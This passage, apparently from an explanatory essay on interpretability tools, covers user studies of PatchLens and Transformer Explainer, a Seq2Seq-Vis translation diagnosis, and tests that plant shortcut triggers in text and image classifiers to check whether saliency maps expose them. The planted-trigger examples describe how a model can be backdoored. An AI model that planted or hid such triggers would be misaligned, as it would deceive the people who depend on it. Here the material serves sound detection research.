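A third grid shows the new run, which predicts "Paris". Before dragging the state, the user could read it as a list of words, with "France" first and "Paris" third. The new prediction shows that moving this state was enough to change the answer.

The result applies to one layer, one token and one pair of prompts. It doesn't show that the model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower only at that layer and token. Researchers normally repeat the test across many layers, tokens and prompts before generalising. Early testers asked to move several states at once, but Lincroft and colleagues refused because they thought it would make the result harder to understand.

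A patch that changes nothing is harder for beginners to interpret. A researcher learns that the relevant information was probably somewhere else, but a beginner can't tell this result from the effect of a badly chosen prompt or a broken web page. One participant in the main study spent a long time on patching and reported, "I don't think I got it to work".

### Early tests with philosophy students

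Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students. The students ran code in a notebook to apply the logit lens to a smaller Llama model, then tried a question of their own. Nine of the ten who finished found signs of potentially interesting behaviour.

One student looked for gender stereotypes with the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". The word "steward" ranked highly in the middle layers before the model output "co", presumably the start of "copilot". This would not have been visible in the finished reply. The student was unsure how to draw firm conclusions about the model from it, and that caution was appropriate with only a handful of prompts.

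The workshop made some students more confident that they could explain how a language model produces text, but it made others, who had been the most confident at the start, less confident. One of them, who had a background in computer science, wrote, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work". Lincroft and colleagues interpret this loss of confidence as students correcting an inflated view of their own knowledge, because the same students were making competent observations.

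That may be right, but the workshop did not test the students' knowledge, so some of them may have become confused. Either way, their ratings would be a poor guide to the value of the display, because a lesson that didn't challenge their old beliefs might have made them feel better informed.

The workshop also influenced the design. Ten of the 13 students had little or no familiarity with heat maps, and several asked for a more direct view of the tokens at each layer. Others wanted to change the model's states as well as look at them.

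Ten more philosophy students then tried the first complete version. Nine of them filled in the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, and their average was 51.9, below the usual benchmark of 68 for acceptable usability. Two students found the screen crowded. Lincroft and colleagues made the final prediction more prominent but kept the grid dense so that users could see the prediction develop across all the layers at once. The dense grid led to more complaints about clutter or layout in the main study, from 19% of PatchLens users compared with 10% of Transformer Explainer users.

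### The quiz scores

For the main study, Lincroft and colleagues recruited people with no formal training in AI and at least a moderate interest in how it works. They randomly assigned participants to use either PatchLens, with a guided tutorial, or Transformer Explainer. Everyone then answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models and chatbots work.

| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
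|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average self-rated understanding out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |

PatchLens users scored 1.22 questions lower on average than Transformer Explainer users, with a 95% interval from −2.78 to 0.34. The interval largely rules out a PatchLens advantage of more than a third of a question. It is consistent with a tie or with a Transformer Explainer advantage of nearly three questions, which would be large on a quiz of this length. With so few participants, the study could reliably detect only a difference of 2.20 questions or more. The result doesn't show that the two tools teach equally well, and Lincroft and colleagues don't claim that it does.

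The upper limit of a third of a question is less firm than it sounds, because it depends on the exclusion of six people. The researchers excluded four of them for changing their answers about their AI background until they qualified. The exclusions seem reasonable to me, but with all six people included, the difference shrinks to −0.54 and the interval runs from −2.08 to 0.99. People assigned to Transformer Explainer were also more interested in learning about AI from the start, though adjusting for the groups' starting differences hardly changed the result.

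It's also unclear how much either group learned. Both groups scored much higher than the 3.25 average expected from guessing, but 52 of the 61 participants used generative AI at least several times a week and may have known many of the answers already. The study had no quiz beforehand and no group without a tool.

### What the quiz asked

One question accounts for a quarter of the difference. In it, a user asks a chatbot to classify a film review and includes three labelled reviews as examples. Participants had to say what changes inside the model. The correct answer is that the examples are part of the model's input and its weights don't change. Three of the four options mention weights, a word that Transformer Explainer teaches but the PatchLens tutorial never uses.

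PatchLens users had practised this technique, and fourteen of them made up their own series of worked sums for the model to continue. They may have understood what the examples do without knowing the word for it, or they may have learned to use the technique without learning how it works. The quiz doesn't show which. Without that quiz question, the difference is −0.91 out of 12, and the interval still includes zero.

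A bigger limitation is that Lincroft and colleagues restricted the quiz to things either tool could teach. The questions cover topics such as how a chatbot's memory feature works and why models have a maximum input length. One is about how a chatbot came to cite a nonexistent court case, but the correct answer is a general one, that the model predicts likely text in the same way whether the result is true or false. Participants never have to trace a particular error to its cause inside a model, which is where access to hidden states ought to help most. The study therefore tests whether PatchLens is a good general introduction to language models, but provides little evidence about whether non-experts can use it to investigate one.

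We also can't tell from the scores whether simple or faithful displays teach better, because the tools differ in many other ways. PatchLens uses a much larger model, avoids nearly all technical terms and has a nine-part tutorial built around experiments, whereas Transformer Explainer teaches the parts of the network by name. It is also unclear which tool is more faithful. PatchLens covers every layer, but only through an approximate translation into words, while Transformer Explainer displays GPT-2's actual attention weights and probabilities, but only one layer and one attention head at a time.

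### Who wrote their own prompts

The two groups differed most clearly in what they typed. PatchLens users wrote 78 different prompts from scratch, and the Transformer Explainer group wrote one. Most of that group's other prompts continued the sentence already on the screen, and nine people ran no prompt.

Participants adapted many of their PatchLens prompts from the tutorial. The tutorial uses the prompt "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is" to show that a model has access only to what is in its prompt. One participant turned this into a question about their mother's name, which they claimed to have told the model the day before. Another took a pattern of false statements from the arithmetic lesson and wrote that cats are made up of small mice, to see what the model would output about dogs.

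Changing one thing and comparing the results is useful practice for anyone who will later have to explain an error. But the difference between PatchLens and Transformer Explainer users doesn't show that viewing hidden states makes people more curious, because the tools also start users off differently. Each part of the PatchLens tutorial suggests that users try a prompt of their own, and the grid stays empty until they enter something, while Transformer Explainer opens with a working example. Lincroft and colleagues similarly conclude that exploration depends less on what a tool permits than on the kinds of question people learn to ask while using it.

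In an earlier study of Transformer Explainer, run by its designers, 26 of 30 users named its interactivity among the most helpful features, and many specifically mentioned being able to enter their own text. Praise for a feature in one study evidently doesn't mean that users in another will use it much.

### Where people got stuck

PatchLens users found their session slightly less mentally demanding than Transformer Explainer users did. Ten of the 32 PatchLens users rated the mental demand below 7, compared with two of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. Of the four ratings of the experience, only this one differed detectably between the tools. PatchLens scored 59.1 for usability, and both tools fell below the benchmark of 68.

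Judging by their written comments, unfamiliar terms or assumed knowledge bothered 45% of Transformer Explainer users but only 9% of PatchLens users. About a third of PatchLens users had trouble operating the interface, compared with a tenth of Transformer Explainer users. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that PatchLens made the material easier to understand but the interface harder to use.

I think that is only partly right. In the same comments, 38% of PatchLens users had trouble understanding what the rows, layers, cells or values meant, compared with 24% of Transformer Explainer users. The researchers count this as a problem with the visualisation, but somebody who doesn't know what the grid's layers are also doesn't understand the model's layers. The comments were also short, and the two people who sorted them into categories often disagreed at first.

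Participants' ratings of their own understanding were nearly the same in the two groups. When the researchers converted these ratings to the quiz's 100-point scale, PatchLens users rated themselves about 5 points above their accuracy, and Transformer Explainer users about 10 points below. This is weak evidence that detailed displays make people overconfident, because nearly all of the contrast comes from the quiz scores, and the study couldn't establish that those differed. Fifteen people also gave themselves the same rating on all nine topics, so they may not have thought hard about each one.

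### Transformer Explainer against a blog post and a video

Cho and colleagues tested Transformer Explainer on 90 people who knew little about generative AI. A third used the tool, a third read a popular illustrated blog post about GPT-2, and a third watched a popular video series. Everyone had up to 45 minutes, then took a seven-question quiz without access to the material.

People who used Transformer Explainer answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, significantly more than either of the other groups. The result is credible, though the conditions favoured the tool somewhat. The tool's designers wrote the quiz around learning objectives they had chosen with three instructors, two of whom were co-authors. They also tested only whether the tool was better than the other materials, not whether it was worse. They excluded 38 of the 128 participants for failing simple checks or paying too little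 attention, so the result applies to people who made an effort.

The video group rated their understanding about as highly as Transformer Explainer users did, but scored lower on the quiz. One viewer rated their understanding 4 out of 5, then admitted to not remembering the details when they took the quiz. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth explanation can create a feeling of understanding that doesn't last. If so, an easy-to-follow display may make it harder for readers to notice what they have missed.

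Quiz scores were comparatively low on the feedforward network, the only topic without its own interactive element in Transformer Explainer. This fits the idea that people learn best about the parts they can manipulate, although the feedforward network may just be harder to understand.

The study is good evidence that interactive lessons work better than passive ones. It provides little evidence about whether displays should be simple or faithful, because all three groups studied the same account of a transformer.

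### Falling scores and rising confidence

In a larger experiment, interactivity did less to help people learn about language models. In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) analysed results from 605 people who studied one of four AI topics through an interactive web page or a PDF of the same material, or had no tutorial. The page on language models let users hide a word in a sentence and see which words a model would put in its place.

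Test scores on language models fell in all three groups, while scores on the other three topics generally rose. The fall was statistically significant for the two groups with a tutorial, yet both rated their own AI literacy higher than before. The interactive group's average rating rose from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5. People who did more on the page tended to report larger gains in literacy, but the researchers report no such link with test scores.

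Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to grasp because they work with probabilities. Lincroft and colleagues suggest instead that the problem may be how the tutorial represented the model, and that showing the model's internal states might work better. Neither explanation accounts for the fall among people who had no tutorial, though that fall was small enough to be due to chance.

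A more mundane explanation is that the questions changed. The first test was about a model that summarises scientific papers, and the second was about a lawyer who uses a chatbot to write a legal brief. If the second test was harder, scores would fall regardless of what people had learned. Both tests also covered the risks of using language models and ways to reduce them, and people could learn little about either from watching a model fill in a blank.

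So the experiment is weak evidence that displays of language models fail to teach. It is better evidence that self-ratings can rise without any improvement in scores, as happened in both tutorial groups.

### High ratings without a test

Many evaluations of visualisations collect only ratings. In *NeuroViz*, Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) present a tool that animates the training of a small feedforward network, with green pulses for signals and red pulses for corrections. They asked 31 graduate students in computer science and data science to rate it alongside six other tools.

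NeuroViz had the highest average usability score, at 80.97. TensorFlow Playground, another tool for experimenting with small networks, scored 77.82, and Transformer Explainer scored 66.85. NeuroViz also had the highest trust rating. Of the 26 students who gave a clear answer, 19 said the tools had changed how transparent they found neural networks.

None of this shows that anyone understood a network better. The students spent five to seven minutes on each tool, had no set task and took no quiz. They rated their confidence in the accuracy of each tool's results, but nobody checked whether that confidence was justified, so a tool that animated the wrong calculation just as smoothly could have earned the same scores.

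The ranking also compares tools with different purposes. Netron, which draws the structure of a model file, came last with 59.76, partly because it offers little explanation. An engineer checking how the layers in a file connect may still want Netron, since NeuroViz wouldn't help with that. NeuroViz doesn't display sequence models, so its lead over Transformer Explainer isn't relevant to readers who want to understand one. The lead is also uncertain, because Sharma and Rawassizadeh write that every student used all seven tools in one session, but also that they evaluated Transformer Explainer in a separate phase.

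### Misreading a correct picture

A simple display can mislead readers even when everything in it is explained. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, using saliency maps of short reviews in which a deeper red meant that a word was more important to the model. They pointed to one word in each review and asked readers to rate, from 1 to 7, how important it had been to the model. The colour already gave the answer, so nothing else about the word should have affected the rating.

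They chose the colours at random to separate the effect of the colour from that of the word. Across 7,500 ratings by 50 people, colour had by far the strongest influence, so readers broadly understood the map. But ratings also rose with the length of the word, up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word makes a larger patch of colour. Readers also rated words as more important in shorter sentences, and when the words had a strong positive or negative meaning. The effect of meaning suggests that people confused what influenced the model with what would have influenced them.

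One participant saw a red full stop and gave it only a 3, because they couldn't see why a full stop would be important. A landlord could make the same mistake with the message sorter. Even if a faithful map coloured the exclamation mark dark red, the landlord might discount it and still believe that the model had responded to "leaking". People most need a map to reveal surprising causes like this one.

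Schuff and colleagues found the effect of word length again with German sentences and a fact-checking task, and a third time with colours from integrated gradients, a real saliency method. Some other effects appeared in only one or two of the three studies. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the influence of word length, which supports Strobelt and colleagues' preference for position over colour. The bar charts were both more accurate and more readable than the colours.

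Technical training doesn't reliably prevent misreading. Lincroft and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, in which data scientists who used interpretability tools in their work trusted the results too much and drew conclusions that the methods couldn't support. PatchLens carries the same risk, since a user who changes "Rome" to "Paris" with one drag may think they have found where the model stores the fact. Lincroft and colleagues want each result's limits to appear beside it, and they acknowledge that the current version only partly does this.

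## Tracing one failure to its cause, and what a tool must allow

The quizzes and ratings in these studies never required anyone to trace a wrong output to its source in the model. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2018) work through such a case in *Seq2Seq-Vis*, from the first complaint to a tested correction. Several of them had built LSTMVis two years earlier. Their newer tool is for developers of models that turn one sequence into another, such as translation systems.

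The model in the case study translates German into English. A user of the tool, whom the paper calls a model trainer, learns of a bad translation of "Die längsten Reisen fangen an, wenn es auf den Straßen dunkel wird". The translation should read "The longest journeys begin, when it gets dark in the streets", but the model produced "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets". The model left out "dunkel" ("dark"). It also made "journeys" singular, an error the case study does not pursue.

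### Five places to look

The model works in five stages. An encoder turns the German words into hidden states, and a decoder keeps a second series of hidden states for the English written so far. Attention determines how much each German state contributes to the next English word. A prediction step then gives every possible next word a probability, and a search procedure assembles the words into a sentence. The analyst considers each stage in turn as a possible cause of the failure.

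If the encoder had garbled "dunkel", the later stages could not have translated it. The analyst can't check this from the numbers in the hidden state, so Seq2Seq-Vis searches the saved states of 50,000 training sentences for the twenty most similar ones and lists their sentences with the matching words highlighted. Most of the highlighted words are forms of "dunkel", so the encoder seems to be working. A few, such as "db", are oddities that may be worth removing from the training data.

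The analyst wants to know whether the decoder's state at the critical point leads towards "dark". She looks up the neighbours of the states at "gets" and "streets", then moves the highlight one word to the right to see what came next in the training sentences. The next words include "dark", "darker" and "darkness", so similar states have led to the right word before.

The tool draws attention as lines between German and English words, with thicker lines for larger weights. After "gets", the line to "dunkel" is very thick, so the analyst rules out attention as well.

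The prediction view lists the most probable next words with a bar for each. "To" comes first, with "dark" close behind. This is, strictly speaking, a mistake by the model, but Strobelt and colleagues do not count it as the cause because the search is supposed to correct such small mistakes. A word that is slightly less probable now can lead to a more probable sentence overall.

That leaves the search. The tool draws it as a tree of the partial translations kept at each step, and "dark" appears nowhere in the tree.

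### How a narrow search drops the better sentence

Always taking the most probable next word can commit a translation to a bad beginning. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial translations. At each step it extends each of them with every possible next word and multiplies the new word's probability by the probability of the text so far. It then keeps the K most probable results, where K is the beam size.

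In an invented example, the search has kept two partial translations. One ends in "when it gets" and has a probability of 0.50, and the other ends in "when it comes" and has a probability of 0.40. The three best extensions are:

| Partial translation | Next word | Text so far | Best ending | Finished sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| … when it gets **to** | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.30 | 0.060 |
| … when it comes **to** | 0.48 | 0.192 | 0.25 | 0.048 |
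| … when it gets **dark** | 0.36 | 0.180 | 0.60 | 0.108 |

With K at 2, the search discards "dark", even though it is the second most probable word after "gets", because an extension of the other partial translation ranks above it. The search therefore never reaches the ending that would have made the "dark" sentence the most probable, and it returns a different sentence, with a probability of 0.060. With K at 3, the search keeps "dark" and returns its sentence, with a probability of 0.108.

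In the real case, the analyst clicks on "dark" in the list of predictions. The tool holds the translation fixed up to and including that word and continues the search from there. This produces the correct translation, and Strobelt and colleagues conclude that the most likely cause of the failure was a beam that was too narrow.

The evidence doesn't quite establish this. If the probability of the best ending after "dark" in the example were 0.30 instead of 0.60, the finished sentence would have a probability of 0.054, less than the wrong sentence's 0.060. The analyst would see the same evidence, since "to" and "dark" would still be close, the tree would still lack "dark", and forcing the word could still produce the correct translation. But a wider beam would keep returning the wrong sentence.

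*Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, calls the first situation a search error, because the search misses the translation that the model scores highest. The second is a model error, because the model gives a worse translation the higher score. To tell them apart, the analyst has to compare the total scores of the two finished sentences. Strobelt and colleagues say that "dark" leads to the more probable sentence, but their text gives neither score.

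### Three things the diagnosis needed

Older translation programs followed rules that people had written. When a program made a mistake, an engineer could find the rule responsible, look up the examples that had motivated it, and try variations. Strobelt and colleagues want the same for neural networks. They say a tool should let its user examine each of the model's decisions, connect a decision to training examples, and test alternatives.

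Without a view of each stage, the analyst would have known only that a word was missing. An obvious fix would have been to add more training sentences with "dunkel", but the encoder already seemed to handle the word. An attention map alone would have been puzzling, since it shows a strong link to a word that never appears in the translation. Nobody could have known beforehand that the search tree would be the important view, which supports the objection to choosing the relevant details in advance.

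But the case doesn't support showing every number either. The analyst needed one readable view of every stage. An earlier design showed the hidden states as lines, as in LSTMVis, and the domain scientists who saw it rejected the lines as too noisy.

Only the link to training examples made it possible to check the first two stages. The link can also show that a state is ambiguous for a good reason. In a model that converts dates, Strobelt and colleagues looked up the state after the letters "M" and "a", and its neighbours were split almost evenly between "March" and "May". Sometimes the fault is in the training examples, as with the half-translated examples that led Claude Opus 4.6 to answer in Russian.

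Because the analyst could test alternatives, she could have found that her diagnosis was wrong. If the model had continued with nonsense after "dark", she would have had to go back to the decoder. Without the test, she would have known only that the earlier stages seemed to work, and she would have been guessing about the last one.

### How firmly the first four stages are cleared

Strobelt and colleagues describe training samples as a proxy for understanding a decision. The twenty neighbours are the states most similar to the one in question, but they may not come from the examples that shaped the model's behaviour. A state for "dunkel" might resemble other states for "dunkel" only because the word is the same, and still lack a detail that the decoder needs.

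The similarity measure could also mislead. The tool ranks neighbours by dot product, which depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as how closely their directions match. The dot product of (1, 1) with itself is 2, but with (3, 0) it is 3, so a longer vector that points in a different direction counts as closer than an identical one. Scaling all the vectors to the same length would prevent this, but the paper does not mention doing so.

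The analyst ruled out attention as the cause by looking at the thickness of a line, and the dispute over attention maps gives good reason to doubt that inference. Seq2Seq-Vis allows a better test, in which a user selects an English word, clicks on German words to give them more weight, and reruns the model. Strobelt and colleagues demonstrate this on the date model but don't use it on "dunkel". If extra weight on "dunkel" had made "dark" rank above "to", attention would have been part of the cause.

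Checking the stages one by one also assumes that only one is at fault. "To" beat "dark" by a small margin, so a slight weakness in the encoder, decoder or attention could have made the difference. Strobelt and colleagues acknowledge that the stages are hard to separate. The analyst established that none of the first three stages has an obvious fault and that the fourth has a small one.

### Why a wider beam is not a general repair

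Strobelt and colleagues present forcing "dark" as a local fix that repairs one sentence, and they leave the general fix for later. The natural candidate is a larger K. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) measured what happens when the search finds the translation the model scores highest.

Nobody can list every possible translation of a sentence, but an exact search can find the most probable one. Each added word lowers a translation's probability, so the program can abandon a partial translation as soon as its probability drops below that of the best complete one found so far. The search is still too slow for practical use. Stahlberg and Byrne used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

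| Search | Missed the highest-scoring translation | Returned an empty translation | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable word each time | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam size 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For over half the sentences, the model gave its highest score to an empty translation. Ordinary beam search produced decent translations partly because it failed to find these empty ones. A beam of 100 took ten times as long as a beam of 10 and still missed the highest-scoring translation 53.6% of the time. Large beams also lowered BLEU because the translations became too short. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) gives an example in which the empty translation ranks first and the best one ranks tenth, so even a search that found all ten would choose the empty one.

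Engineers often divide a translation's score by its length to avoid favouring short translations. Stahlberg and Byrne found that this adjustment corrected the lengths, but exact search with it still had a slightly lower BLEU score than beam search of width 10 without it (36.4 against 37.0) on the sentences they tested. They conclude that the underlying fault is in the model.

So an engineer who widened the beam for every sentence because of the "dunkel" case might recover "dark" here but lose words elsewhere. The only way to find out is to run the changed system on many other sentences, a step that none of the three requirements includes.

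### What a worked case can show

Strobelt and colleagues evaluated Seq2Seq-Vis through worked cases of this kind. They report over 5,500 page views and 156 GitHub stars two months after release. They met regularly with experts during the design but ran no user study of the finished tool.

The "dunkel" case shows that somebody who understands all five stages can use this tool to trace a symptom to a probable cause. It can't show how often that happens, how long it takes or how often the analyst settles on the wrong cause. It also doesn't show that the whole display was necessary, because the list of predictions and the search tree contain everything in the final diagnosis. An experienced engineer might have opened those two first.

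These limits are common in the field. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (2023), a survey of visualisation tools for machine learning, found that papers often drew broad conclusions from a few experts and well-understood datasets. To measure how often a tool leads people to the right cause, researchers need faults whose causes they already know.

### Models with no separate encoder and no beam

Most current language models read the prompt and write the answer with the same stack of layers, so an analyst has to ask at which layer and token the information was lost, rather than whether the encoder or the decoder failed. Attention happens in many layers instead of in a single step. The prediction step is much the same as before, but the program usually draws each word at random according to its probability instead of searching for a likely sequence.

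If the model samples its words, one bad translation might be due to chance, so the first thing to find out is how often the error occurs. With the probabilities in the invented example, "to" would follow "gets" in 40% of runs and "dark" in 36%. Lowering the temperature would not help here, because at 0.1 "to" would be almost three times as likely as "dark".

*A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) describes a model's possible outputs as a sampling tree, where each node is a partial text. TreeTracer, a tool from *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026), merges many sampled outputs into one branching diagram. This would help an analyst see how common an error is. However, TreeTracer keeps only the most frequent sentence structures, so a rare failure could disappear.

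The closest successor to clicking on "dark" is *TokenScope* (Esmaeili, 2026), a tool for models that write code. It shows the probability of each token, the leading alternatives, and the margin between the top two. A user can replace any token, let the model continue, and compare the branches. In one example, the user changes "return" to "print" in a sorting function. For long programs, the tool can average its measures over a line or a block.

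A margin of 0.04 between "to" and "dark" would draw attention to the right place. A confident mistake would not stand out, because, as Esmaeili points out, the margin measures decisiveness, not correctness. TokenScope displays attention weights but no hidden states, so it offers little help in explaining why the wrong word ranked higher. It has no link to training examples, and the paper reports no evaluation with users.

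### A reversed number with two digits swapped

In *InTraVisTo*, Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025) look further inside a model. They asked a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to reverse the number 13843234. It wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping the 8 and the 3 next to it.

Like PatchLens, InTraVisTo shows a grid of tokens decoded from the hidden states. Models like this one have one table of vectors for reading tokens and another for writing them, and early states are easier to decode with the first. The tool therefore blends the two, with the blend at layer ℓ of L given by

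W_ℓ = (1 − ℓ/L) × W_in + (ℓ/L) × W_out

The tool can also decode what a single attention or feedforward step added. At the position of the wrong digit, Brunello and colleagues found an "8" in the output of a feedforward step around layer 29, but the running vector still decoded as "3". They suggest that the model computed the right digit but failed to carry it forward. As support, they note that this step contributed 1.7% of the flow in the tool's diagram, while the others at that layer contributed at least 1.8%, but that difference is too small to be strong evidence.

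They then tested the idea by changing a hidden state h:

h ← h + (h · e_3) × (e_8 − e_3)

Here e_3 and e_8 are the vectors for the two digits, scaled to length one. The formula removes the part of h that points towards "3" and adds the same amount of "8". The model then wrote 432348313, which has the first eight digits in the right order but an extra 3 at the end. Brunello and colleagues attribute the extra digit to the artificial state, which the network would not have produced on its own.

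The test puts an "8" into the network and gets an "8" out, which is only weak evidence of why the model wrote "3". Injecting a "7" would be a useful control. If a "7" came out just as easily, the result would not support the idea that the network lost an "8". Forcing the output to begin with "432348" and letting the unaltered model continue, as Seq2Seq-Vis does, would help to show whether the injection caused the extra digit.

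InTraVisTo lets people examine internal states, which it decodes approximately, and test alternatives. It does not meet the remaining requirement, a link to training examples. Brunello and colleagues report no user study.

### Long written reasoning

When a model writes thousands of words before it answers, nobody can inspect every token in this way. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that works on the written reasoning. It splits the text into sentences and uses a language model to work out which sentences depend on which. It checks facts by web search and deductions with a logic program, then draws arcs from each suspected error to the later steps that rely on it.

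One participant, a mathematics student with little knowledge of AI, followed these links back through 97 steps of a wrong calculation. She found a subtraction where the model had not reduced the thousands digit, despite the instruction in the text to borrow one from it. This is much like the "dunkel" diagnosis, except that the stages here are sentences.

The automatic checks produce many false alarms. On 13 texts that people had annotated, ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors on average, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5 with a simple yes-or-no prompt found 66% of the errors, and 43% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. The 16 participants rated ReasonDiag highly, but several complained that when it finds a problem, it "only marks it but does not resolve it".

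ReasonDiag lacks the third requirement, because a user can't correct a step and see what the model does next. Its evidence comes from the web, which can show that a statement is false but not where the model learned it. It also examines decisions only as far as they appear in the model's written reasoning. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI and Google provided only summaries of their models' reasoning in March 2026. An analyst of those models would be checking a summary of a text that may misdescribe the computation.

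*ReasoningLens* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) handles texts of tens of thousands of tokens by folding routine steps under broader ones. On 130 texts with inserted errors, its overall F1 score ranged from 66 to 82 out of 100, depending on which language model did the checking. The best score for logical errors was only 60. The system suggests remedies for the errors it finds, but the evaluation doesn't test whether they work.

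### Finding the training text

The second requirement has become the hardest to meet, partly because the training data is so large. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces a language model's output back to trillions of training tokens. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, for each word of the output the program uses a sorted index to find the longest passage starting there that also occurs in the training data. It then drops any match that lies inside a longer one.

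These are real passages from the training data, but they are matched word for word. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did poorly on code snippets longer than 15 tokens after their variables were renamed, because every new name breaks the match. OLMoTrace also wouldn't have helped much with "dunkel", since a word missing from the output can't be looked up. An analyst could search for "when it gets to the streets", but to learn how the model handled the missing word, she would need to compare hidden states, which Seq2Seq-Vis can do but none of these newer tools can.

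## Tests in which the fault is known in advance

A planted fault is a defect that researchers put into a model on purpose. Because they know what is wrong, they can count how often a display leads people to it. Seq2Seq-Vis's three requirements and the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores can't provide that count, because none of them involves a known fault.

An engineer could test a display on the landlord's message sorter by adding the made-up word "zorp" to some of the training messages and labelling all of those urgent. After training, she adds "zorp" to routine messages. If the sorter now marks them urgent, she knows that the word affects its output and can check whether the display reveals this. She can also train a second sorter on the original messages and check whether users of the display report a fault that this sorter doesn't have.

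Her result applies only to faults like the one she planted. A display that reveals "zorp" every time may be useless for a sorter that fails on long messages. Researchers can't plant a fault they haven't thought of. They can only keep the fault secret from the people who use the display, which makes it unexpected for those people but not for whoever designed the test.

### Planted words in text classifiers

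In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used planted words to compare saliency methods, because the methods often disagree. When four methods were applied to the same BERT model and the same sentence from a film review, one gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, two gave it the lowest and the fourth gave it a middling score.

They invented new tokens, such as #0 and #1, and planted three kinds of shortcut:

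- Single token: the presence of #0 or #1 decides the label.
- Token in context: #0 or #1 decides the label, but only if another special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first decides the label.

The two-token shortcuts imitate a real fault. Other researchers had found that classifiers of film reviews largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", in which the "3" is meaningful only with "out of 10".

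Bastings and colleagues inserted the shortcuts into copies of real texts, which made each dataset 20% larger, and trained LSTM and BERT classifiers on the mixture. Then they checked that the models had learned to use the shortcuts. On texts where only the shortcut predicted the label, these models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.6 percentage points at most, so a standard test would not have revealed the fault.

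They scored each saliency method by precision. If the shortcut has k tokens,

precision = (shortcut tokens among the k highest-scoring tokens) / k

averaged over all the texts. A method that always finds one token of a pair and misses the other scores 0.5. These are the results for long film reviews from IMDb:

| Method | Model | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
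| Gradient length | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient length | BERT | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Gradient times input | BERT | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Integrated gradients | BERT | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| LIME | BERT | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Gradient length measures the length of a token's gradient vector. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of steps from a blank input to the real one. LIME masks random words many times and fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs. The last two methods have several versions, and the table shows one of the better ones for each model.

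Nearly every method passed the test on these reviews when the shortcut was a single token. The two-token shortcuts showed clearer differences between the methods, and the best method depended on the model. Gradient length was the best choice for BERT, but in the LSTM it usually found only one of the two tokens.

Small choices in the calculation also mattered. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the numbers in the gradient instead of measuring its length, precision for BERT fell to between 0.34 and 0.46 on every dataset. Averaging lets positive and negative numbers cancel, so a gradient of (3, −3) has an average of 0 but a length of about 4.2. Other researchers had used the average and concluded that saliency maps were poor at finding planted words.

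Even a perfectly precise map that marks both tokens of an ordered pair doesn't show that their order decides the label, so a developer would still have to work out the rule. Bastings and colleagues also trained each model only once, on English texts with two possible labels.

Neither the LSTM nor BERT is a current model. The protocol can still be used because it doesn't depend on the model. But the rankings didn't carry over from the LSTM to BERT, so they can't be assumed to hold for a large language model.

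### Whether people reject a faulty model

A saliency map can highlight the right thing without changing what its reader decides. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested this with image classifiers in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. To plant one fault, they put every bird in the training pictures against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it sorted pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97% accuracy. The saliency maps highlighted the backgrounds.

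They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Each person saw photographs of dogs with a model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. For the three saliency methods studied, median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds. Most people noticed that the second model's maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended the model anyway.

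People were much firmer about other faults. A model trained on wrong labels got medians of 1, 2 and 1, and people also rejected a model whose top layer the researchers had reset to random weights. But they said they had based these judgements mainly on the models' wrong predictions, so the maps contributed least here.

Adebayo and colleagues point out that this may apply only to dogs, since people who can't judge the predictions might pay more attention to the maps. The study also had no group that saw predictions without maps.

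A second study by much the same team has largely superseded it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added the missing group and told only some participants what kind of fault to look for. They also defined more carefully what counts as faulty. One of their models estimates a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand, and the planted shortcut is a hospital tag on the X-rays of the youngest group. They take X-rays that have no tag and that the model assigns to another group, add the tag, and compute

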